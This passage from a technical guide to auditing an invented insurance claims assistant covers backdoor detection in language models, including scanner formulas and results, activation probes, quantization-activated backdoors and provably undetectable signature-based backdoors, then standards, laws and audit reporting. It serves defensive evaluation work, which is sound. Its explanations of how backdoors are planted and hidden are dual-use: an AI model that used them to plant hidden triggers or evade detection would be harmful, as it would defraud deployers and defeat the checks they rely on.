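The score in the third step is an average over the questions p:

L(x) = average of [ γ × A(x, p) + δ × E(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p) ]

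Here x is a candidate trigger. A measures how strongly the model attends to x while processing the question, since backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E is mainly the randomness of the answer, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains with x in the prompt. The Greek letters are weights the researchers chose. A real trigger should make all three terms small.

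They tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or to rank it in the top ten.

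Finding no false alarms in 13 models is weak evidence, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% by the formula for tests with no successes. The 88% is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 74% to 95%, and would be wider if it accounted for many of the 41 being variants of the same few models.

The researchers also ran BAIT and another recent tool, ICLScan, on most of the models with a fixed response:

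| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival tools did worse than their developers had claimed. But the test models came from the scanner's designers, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

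The scanner's task is easier because many triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that different words could produce the harmful behaviour. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could deliberately train a model to be this precise.

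Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one layer among several. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and has not been tried on models that also process images, so it is no help with the damage classifier. A backdoor with a subtler effect would be a harder test for it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that answers normally but adds a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence when the trigger is present.

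### Looking inside the model

The evaluator of the claims assistant at least knows that the most damaging hidden behaviour would be an unjustified payment. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether someone who knows the harmful action can work back to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input, can reveal a trigger very accurately once it appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to separate triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers, which an evaluator normally doesn't. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers trained on activations detected when test models were about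 to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on general examples that didn't include the trigger.

Such a classifier is probably more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing before deployment, because it can't detect a trigger until somebody uses it. It also has to look for the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Through most of the later layers, classifiers that identify the language of the model's internal signals still labelled them English, so a monitor checking those layers for French would have detected nothing.

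An evaluator who has a trusted base model can compare it with the fine-tuned version and look only for what changed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a comparison method on a public model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a useful lead. The contractor's classifier has a public base model to compare it with, but the insurer has no earlier, trusted version of its language model.

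With an API alone, an evaluator can only try inputs and look for odd answers. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. One participant, zxsimon, lists sending random prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work" in the blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The puzzle models were also almost 50 times the size of the largest model in Microsoft's tests, so the 88% detection rate may not hold for them.

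### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

A trigger can be a change to the model itself instead of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model activated its backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that quantization can have the same effect. Quantization rounds the weights, changing each one slightly, and this normally reduces accuracy only a little. But the rounding rule is public, so an attacker can choose weights that make the model behave well at full precision and badly after rounding.

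The evaluator therefore needs to scan the insurer's 4-bit copy as well as the developer's 16-bit weights. If quantization alone activates the behaviour, ordinary tests of the 4-bit copy have a good chance of exposing it, because there is no secret phrase to guess. The evaluator can check for this with little effort by running the same 1,000 claims through both versions and reading every large difference. An attacker could also combine the two methods so that the quantized model misbehaves only when a claim contains a secret phrase, which this check would probably miss.

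### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

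The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with the company's key. The construction guarantees only that someone with black-box access, who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one, can't find an input on which they differ.

In the second construction, even an evaluator with the weights and the training data can't detect a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and procedure, but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers to plant the backdoor. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, but not the deep networks in the claims assistant.

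Both results assume that the trainer is malicious, that the evaluator has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. That seems right, and it is a good reason never to certify a model as free of backdoors.

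Screening is still worthwhile, because many attackers can't build anything so sophisticated. A dishonest claims handler who mislabels photographs controls neither the random numbers nor the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. Kaneko has since proved that a trigger rule too hard for a defender to learn is also too hard for an attacker to plant through poisoned labels. To plant the rule, the attacker must get the training procedure to learn it from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure. In the experiments, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, on a rule based on a full cryptographic-style key.

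The proof concerns reconstructing a rule from examples of inputs that do and don't trigger it, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no such examples. Kaneko showed that PICCOLO can help produce them when the trigger combines up to eight strings, but it mostly failed at ten. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly, as the contractor could.

### What an alarm is worth

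Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or 4.3%, are real. In general:

P(backdoor, given an alarm) = d × b / [ d × b + f × (1 − b) ]

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of models that have a backdoor. Nobody knows b for public models, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the evaluator already had good reason for suspicion, and put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10 before the scan, an alarm would raise it to 83%.

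A clean result from the same scanner lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, if the 90% detection rate applies to that kind of backdoor. A clean result doesn't change the chance of a trigger that the scanner can't detect.

If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, alarms from both would raise the chance of a backdoor to 67%. But two tools that both look for a sudden drop in randomness are likely to wrongly flag the same clean models.

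If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of all alarms to be real. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm, whereas Microsoft's researchers used 13.

### Two scans of the claims assistant

In the invented case, trigger inversion flags a possible backdoor in the damage classifier. A patch of yellow and black stripes covering 1.5% of the photograph makes the classifier grade most pictures as "total loss", while every other grade needs a patch at least six times as large.

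The evaluator pastes the suspected trigger onto 500 new photographs of minor damage, and the classifier labels 310 of them total losses, so the effect is real. To find the cause, the evaluator runs the same test on its own substitute classifier, which shares the base model but was trained on 5,000 other photographs. The substitute makes the same mistake on 240 of the 500. The evaluator also searches the contractor's training data and finds striped tape in 900 pictures, nearly all of them correctly labelled wrecks in recovery yards that tape off dangerous vehicles. This is a natural Trojan, a trigger that nobody seems to have planted.

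A claimant could still exploit it by putting tape on a car. The evaluator reports it as a weakness in robustness, and the contractor adds photographs of lightly damaged cars with tape on them to the training data and retrains the classifier. The evaluator then needs to repeat the photograph tests on the new version.

If the evidence had pointed to tampering, the insurer should have taken the classifier out of use, kept a copy for investigators and started again from a trusted base model. Repairing the classifier would have been risky. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, though *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that one specialised kind of retraining has improved removal. Filtering out striped patches would not have been enough if similar patterns also triggered the backdoor.

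The language model's scan raises no alarm. To find out whether that result means much, the evaluator plants a harmless backdoor, with a different trigger each time, in ten copies of the model and scans the 4-bit versions. The scanner finds eight. The evaluator then compares the 16-bit and 4-bit versions on 1,000 ordinary claims and finds no difference that rounding wouldn't explain. The entry reads:

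The scan found no backdoor in the 4-bit language model. In a trial on the same model, the scanner detected 8 of 10 planted backdoors with short, fixed triggers. It was not tested on triggers based on meaning or context, and the developer's training data was not available for review.

The insurer keeps the payment limit because it would cap the loss from a single claim, whatever the trigger was. It also sets an alert for approved claims that share an unusual phrase, since a fraudster who had paid for a backdoor would presumably use it more than once.

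## Judging the findings against standards and law, and reporting them

In the invented claims-assistant example, the evaluator's findings include 22 wrongful payments in 200 attacked claims, a quantized model traced to signed weights, and a damage classifier that mistakes striped tape for a wreck. The insurer wants to know whether these results are good enough. The evaluator can answer for the wrongful payments because the two sides agreed on a 2% threshold before testing. Published standards and laws contain many requirements to resist attacks but little guidance on how much resistance is enough.

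### Where the criteria come from

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their cybersecurity measures must, where appropriate, address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. The requirements now start in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

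The claims assistant probably falls outside Article 15 because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the handling of motor claims. A health insurer that built a similar system to set premiums would probably count as its provider and so have to meet Article 15, even though other people trained the models.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply once the European Commission has published the standard's reference. An evaluator can get ideas for tests from a draft harmonised standard, but following the draft doesn't yet give a provider that presumption. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, is intended as an interim aid until the EU approves the standards. It predates the law that moved the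 deadlines, so an evaluator shouldn't take dates from it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more useful for the claims assistant because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it as EN 304 223 in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. It is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

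Its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the requirements apply directly to the insurer:

- Developers and deployers shall design the system to withstand adversarial attacks.
- A deployer that uses a poorly documented component, such as the volunteer's 4-bit model, shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it.
- Developers and deployers shall rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
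- Developers shall publish hashes of the model components they supply to others.
- The system shall have only the permissions on other systems that its job requires.

The standard only recommends using independent security testers and keeping a log of changes to the system prompt, so the insurer could conform without hiring an outside evaluator. The standard also doesn't set a numerical threshold for "withstand". One assessor might fail release 4.2 for its 11% attack success rate, while another might accept it because the insurer had considered attacks during design. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating systems against these provisions, which may reduce such disagreements.

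US guidance is less settled. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It arranges its advice under the outcomes of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which describe what an organisation should achieve but set no pass marks. One of its three focus areas, "Secure", covers the risks of bringing an AI system into an organisation. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists customer service among the examples, which is fairly close to handling claims. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, so anyone citing the profile should check which draft is current.

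NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI, known as COSAiS. NIST NCCoE's *Comment & Save the Date Now! NIST Cyber AI Profile Preliminary Draft* mentions them as a topic for a January workshop. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies but optional for private insurers.

The most detailed checklist, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, has 191 requirements. Its 12 chapters include one on the model supply chain and one on adversarial robustness. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle personal data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for those that need protection from sophisticated attackers. The claims assistant belongs at least at level 2.

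An evaluator can check each OWASP requirement separately, but a pass can still mean little. For example, requirement C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The organisation sets the schedule, so a deployer that replaces its agent's passwords every five years could arguably pass. OWASP advises citing the version with each requirement number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbering may change. Version 1.0 is the stable edition, and 1.01 is in development.

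Two other OWASP publications are better suited to planning tests than to judging results. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its Top 10 risks for language-model applications on 2 September, together with an Agent Control Standard for systems that act through tools. HackerNoobTips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* describes the first version of OWASP's AI Testing Guide as a repeatable method for testing trustworthiness.

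| Document | Status | Whom it binds | How it sets the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Appropriate" level, no attack rate |
| Harmonised standards for the Act | Awaited | Nobody directly; following one would give a presumption of compliance | Not settled |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Final, December 2025 | Those who adopt it or accept it by contract | "Shall" and "should" provisions, no attack rate |
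| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | Outcomes to achieve |
| AI control overlays (COSAiS) | In preparation | Depends on who adopts them | Selected security controls |
| AISVS 1.0 (OWASP) | Stable | Those who adopt it or accept it by contract | Separate checks at three levels |

For an ordinary deployer, then, any of these documents is most likely to become binding through a contract. The insurer could require its contractor to meet EN 304 223, or AISVS 1.0 at level 2, but it would still have to write its own attack threshold. A regulator or customer may disagree with that threshold, so the report should give the measured rate as well as "pass" or "fail" to let readers apply a stricter limit.

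### Laws that apply to evaluators

California has passed the most detailed law on AI auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), enacted on 9 September, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registration is not a state endorsement.

A covered audit is limited to the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with California law. If the insurer did business in California and hired an evaluator only to learn whether claimants could cheat it, the law would probably not apply, but it probably would if another California law required the insurer to have the controls being evaluated.

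Registered auditors will have to follow independence rules. They may not audit a system that they materially designed, built or operated. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor could therefore join the company soon after signing a favourable report, so the rules are a weaker safeguard than the cooling-off period Brundage and colleagues want from AAL-2 upwards.

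The law also requires auditors to describe the basis for any claims they make about their methods' accuracy or reliability. For a backdoor scanner, that could mean publishing its detection and false-alarm rates. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects.

Governor Newsom signed a second bill, SB 813, the same day. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first framework of its kind in the United States for independent assessments of AI safety risks. According to CIO Dive, the bill sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

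Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and covers the leading AI companies. Neither imposes duties on ordinary deployers.

### Scoring controls from 0 to 3

Because the standards leave so much to judgement, two evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same files. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes fixed scoring rules to reduce this problem. An assessor inspects specified files and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongest). Software then applies the rules to the scores.

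The rules come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and of mitigations against them. The framework links each mitigation to some mandatory controls, which are all necessary, and some compensating ones, any of which will do. The strength of a mitigation is:

μ = min( lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score )

Suppose a mitigation against tampered models has two mandatory controls, scored 3 and 2, and two compensating controls, scored 1 and 2. Its strength is min(2, 2) = 2. Each attack technique also has core mitigations, which block the attack directly, and optional ones. The software uses their strengths to rate how feasible the technique is:

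| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3, easiest for the attacker | At least one core mitigation is at 0 |
| 2 | Every core mitigation is at least 1, but one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | Every core mitigation is at least 2, but one is at 2 or an optional one is at 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one at 2 or more |

The owner separately rates the impact of each technique from 0 to 3. Anyone who questions a rating can trace it back through the rules to the file that produced it. The researchers also used a program to prove that the rules are consistent in certain ways. For example, strengthening a control can never make an attack appear more feasible. This consistency is useful for tracking one system over time or comparing several suppliers, but it doesn't prove that a technique rated 0 would fail if somebody tried it.

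People still have to choose the scores. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls on each of two open-source projects and agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores (60%). All but one of the differences were a single level, so Huang and colleagues think such variation is unlikely to dominate the results. I am less reassured, because both assessors gave a 0 in half of the 18 agreements, and in seven of the 12 disagreements one gave a 0 and the other a higher score. If the control is mandatory for a core mitigation, that difference alone can raise a technique to the highest feasibility rating.

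A larger problem is that many of the scores measure whether a control is present, not how well it works. For jailbreak testing, the scale runs from "absent" through "informal" and "structured" to "routine automated", so a developer whose model failed an automated jailbreak test every night could score 3. At the insurer, the injection detector would probably raise the score for input filtering, yet in the invented test it lowered wrongful payments only from 11% to 8%. The cap on payments for each damage grade did far more to limit losses, but it wouldn't affect the input filtering score.

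Missing evidence scores 0, the same as a missing control. Huang and colleagues chose this rule to avoid giving credit for undocumented security, and they acknowledge that it can overstate the danger. One of their five projects, an example deployment of a cassava leaf classifier, scored 0 on every control, so all 54 techniques received the highest feasibility rating. Those ratings mostly reflect the project's lack of documentation and are weak evidence of whether the attacks would work.

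The results also depend on how strictly an organisation configures the rules. When the researchers made every linked control mandatory, all five projects received the worst possible total, and raising eight controls to the maximum made no difference. In a more realistic trial, they added an automatic component list and a code scanner to copies of two of the projects. Under the normal rules, one of the 54 techniques became less feasible in each copy. The researchers didn't attack any of the projects before or after the changes, so the study can't show whether the ratings predict successful attacks.

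An evaluator can reasonably use such a rubric to find gaps and decide what to test first. The report should show each control's score beside the result of attacking it. If the two disagree, the evaluator should base the opinion on the attack result.

### Forming an opinion

Financial auditors don't grade a company's accounts from 0 to 3. They choose between a few forms of opinion, including one for accounts they couldn't examine properly. An evaluator can adapt the same idea to each security claim:

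- **Supported.** The evidence covers the whole claim, and any measured rate is below the threshold even at the top of its confidence interval.
- **Supported with limits.** The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim, which the report spells out.
- **Not supported.** The evidence contradicts the claim, for instance because the whole interval is above the threshold.
- **Not assessable.** The evidence can't settle the claim either way, because it is missing or the test was too small.

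A deployer could be tempted to hide an unfavorable record, since "not assessable" sounds milder than "not supported". The report should therefore give the reason for each "not assessable" opinion, including whether anyone withheld evidence. Readers should treat such an opinion as providing no assurance about the claim.

When findings conflict, the evaluator first checks that they concern the same version, attacker and unit. A design document may give the payment limit as €2,000 while the live server allows €5,000, because someone raised the limit after the document was written. If the conflict remains, a confirmed attack outweighs a document describing a defence. A successful attack also outweighs any number of failed ones, provided the attacker named in the claim could have carried it out.

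That proviso matters for the photographs. The transfer test's rate of 5.3% was too close to the 5% limit to be conclusive. The striped patch succeeded far more often, but the evaluator had found it using the contractor's weights, which the claimant described in the claim doesn't have.

The evaluator settles the question with another test, also invented. It repeats the search for a patch on its own substitute classifier, which any claimant could build from the public base model. It then pastes the resulting stripes onto 200 new photographs of minor or moderate damage and submits them through the upload page. The classifier being evaluated grades 104 of them (52%, 95% interval 45% to 59%) as severe or total loss. An attacker within the claim's limits can therefore succeed far more than 5% of the time, and averaging this result with the earlier 5.3% would be misleading.

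### The opinion on the claims assistant

The invented findings lead to these opinions:

| Claim | Finding | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Release 4.2 wrongly pays no more than 2% of claims attacked through documents | 22 of 200 (11%, interval 7% to 16%) | Not supported |
| The redesigned version meets the same 2% limit | 3 of 200 (1.5%, interval 0.3% to 4.3%) | Not assessable without a larger test |
| The classifier in release 4.2 gives too high a grade in no more than 5% of attacked claims | 104 of 200 with the striped patch | Not supported |
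| The payment tool pays no more than €2,000 on a claim without human approval | The test copy refused single and split payments above the limit; the live settings match | Supported |
| The 4-bit language model is an unaltered conversion of the developer's signed weights | A rebuild matched all 291 tensors | Supported with limits: the origin of the calibration file rests on the volunteer's statement |
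| Both servers run the approved model file | The standby server had an older file until the evaluator found it; both now match | Supported with limits: only since the correction |
| Nobody deliberately poisoned the training photographs | The evaluator disputed 9 of 300 labels, and the contractor withheld the handlers' names | Not assessable |
| The language model contains no backdoor | A scan found none, but it had missed 2 of 10 simple backdoors planted as a trial | Not assessable |

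An overall grade would conceal more than it revealed. The integrity findings are mostly good and the robustness findings are bad, so an average would suggest a mediocre system. In fact, a claimant can get money out of this one with a doctored document. The written opinion could read:

> Release 4.2 of the claims assistant does not meet its agreed limits for attacks through documents or photographs. Attackers who knew its defences obtained wrongful payments on 22 of 200 attacked claims (11%), against a limit of 2%. A striped patch raised the damage grade in 104 of 200 photographs, against a limit of 5%. The payment tool kept to its €2,000 limit in every test. The language model matches its developer's signed weights, apart from the expected effects of quantization. The evaluator cannot say whether anyone poisoned the classifier's training photographs, or whether the language model contains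 a backdoor. The evaluator advises the insurer to stop release 4.2 from making payments automatically. The redesigned version made fewer wrongful payments, but the test was too small to show that it meets the 2% limit.

The last paragraph follows from the findings, but the decision is the insurer's. The insurer might reasonably keep automatic payments and lower the limit instead, if it can bear the remaining losses. California's law will require covered audit reports to suggest measures for each deficiency where appropriate. An evaluator should describe what a repair must achieve and leave its design to others, because the same law bars auditors from evaluating their own work.

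### What the report must state

Another evaluator should be able to tell from the report exactly what happened and repeat most of it. CalMatters' text of the California law lists a useful minimum: the scope, the results and the documentation behind them, anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The list doesn't expressly mention the attackers' knowledge or budget. Without those two facts, nobody can interpret a success rate, so the report on the claims assistant includes them:

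| Item | Entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2 as of 1 October 2026, with hashes of both model files, the system prompt and the tool settings |
| Claims | The full wording, the thresholds and the date on which both sides agreed them |
| Access | Both models' weights, the contractor's photographs and a test copy with a dummy payment tool; none to the language model's training data |
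| Attacks | Known and adaptive injections, pixel changes, printed stickers and striped patches, with the rule for counting a success |
| Attackers' knowledge and budget | Full details of the defences; two testers for ten working days, 800 automated queries for each of 100 development claims, and ten submissions for each reserved claim |
| Results | Successes, attempts and intervals for every test, including failed and crashed runs |
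| Exclusions | A colluding claims handler, doctored photographs combined with doctored estimates, and backdoor triggers based on meaning |
| Taken on trust | That the contractor delivered all its photographs, and how the volunteer made the calibration file |
| Conflicts of interest | A fixed fee agreed before testing; no other work for the insurer, contractor or suppliers in the past three years |
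| Changes during the work | The evaluator restored the developer's chat template and repeated a sample of the injection tests; the insurer replaced the file on the standby server |

The changes are easy to forget. Most of the document attacks ran with the volunteer's template, so repeating them on the corrected system might give slightly different results.

The evaluator also has to decide who sees which details. The exact wording of a successful injection would be useful to fraudsters, so it belongs in an annex for the insurer and any regulator. The number of successes and the test conditions reveal little, and the insurer shouldn't be able to remove them from a summary it shows to customers.

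### When the opinion expires

An opinion applies to the configuration that the evaluator examined. ETSI's baseline standard recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It doesn't define "major", and a one-line edit to a system prompt can matter more than a large software update. The report should therefore list the changes that end each opinion:

| Change | What lapses | What to repeat |
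|---|---|---|
| New language model, or a newly quantized file | The document-attack result, the model's origin and the backdoor scan | All the work on that model |
| Edited system prompt, chat template or input filter | The document-attack result | Attacks adapted to the new wording or filter |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | The document-attack result and the payment limit | Attacks that aim at the new action |
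| Higher payment limit | The payment-limit opinion and the loss estimate behind the 2% threshold | The limit tests, after both sides reconsider the threshold |
| Retrained classifier | The photograph result, and any price limit that depends on the damage grade | The photograph tests and the search for triggers |
| New version of a library that loads the models | The file inspection | Loading on an isolated machine, then a sample of the attacks |

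A full retest after every small edit would be too expensive for the insurer, but it could first rerun the saved attacks and call the evaluator back if more succeed than before. If fewer succeed, that is weak evidence of improvement, because the testers fitted those attacks to the old configuration. The rerun can show that something has got worse, but it can't renew the evaluator's opinion.

The report should also carry an end date, because attackers improve even if the insurer leaves the system unchanged. Six months might be reasonable for the findings on document attacks, though no study supports that figure. The opinion should end sooner if someone publishes a new technique that works on similar systems. The finding that the 4-bit file matches the developer's weights doesn't become outdated in the same way, because the same file will still match next year.

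In January, ETSI (2026) published a more ambitious specification, TS 104 008, for automated, continuous assessment of whether a system still complies. ETSI argues in its announcement that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. The insurer could have a program check file hashes, tool permissions and payment limits every time the server starts. Adaptive attacks would be much harder to automate, because people still have to work out how to defeat each new defence.

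The insurer's staff will usually know about a change to the system before the evaluator does, so the contract should require them to report it. Other readers, such as regulators, also need a way to check for changes. If the report's first page gives a single hash of the tested configuration and the insurer's server publishes the hash of the current one, they can compare the two in a few seconds. A mismatch would show that the report describes an earlier system, but a match is reliable only if the server publishes the correct hash.
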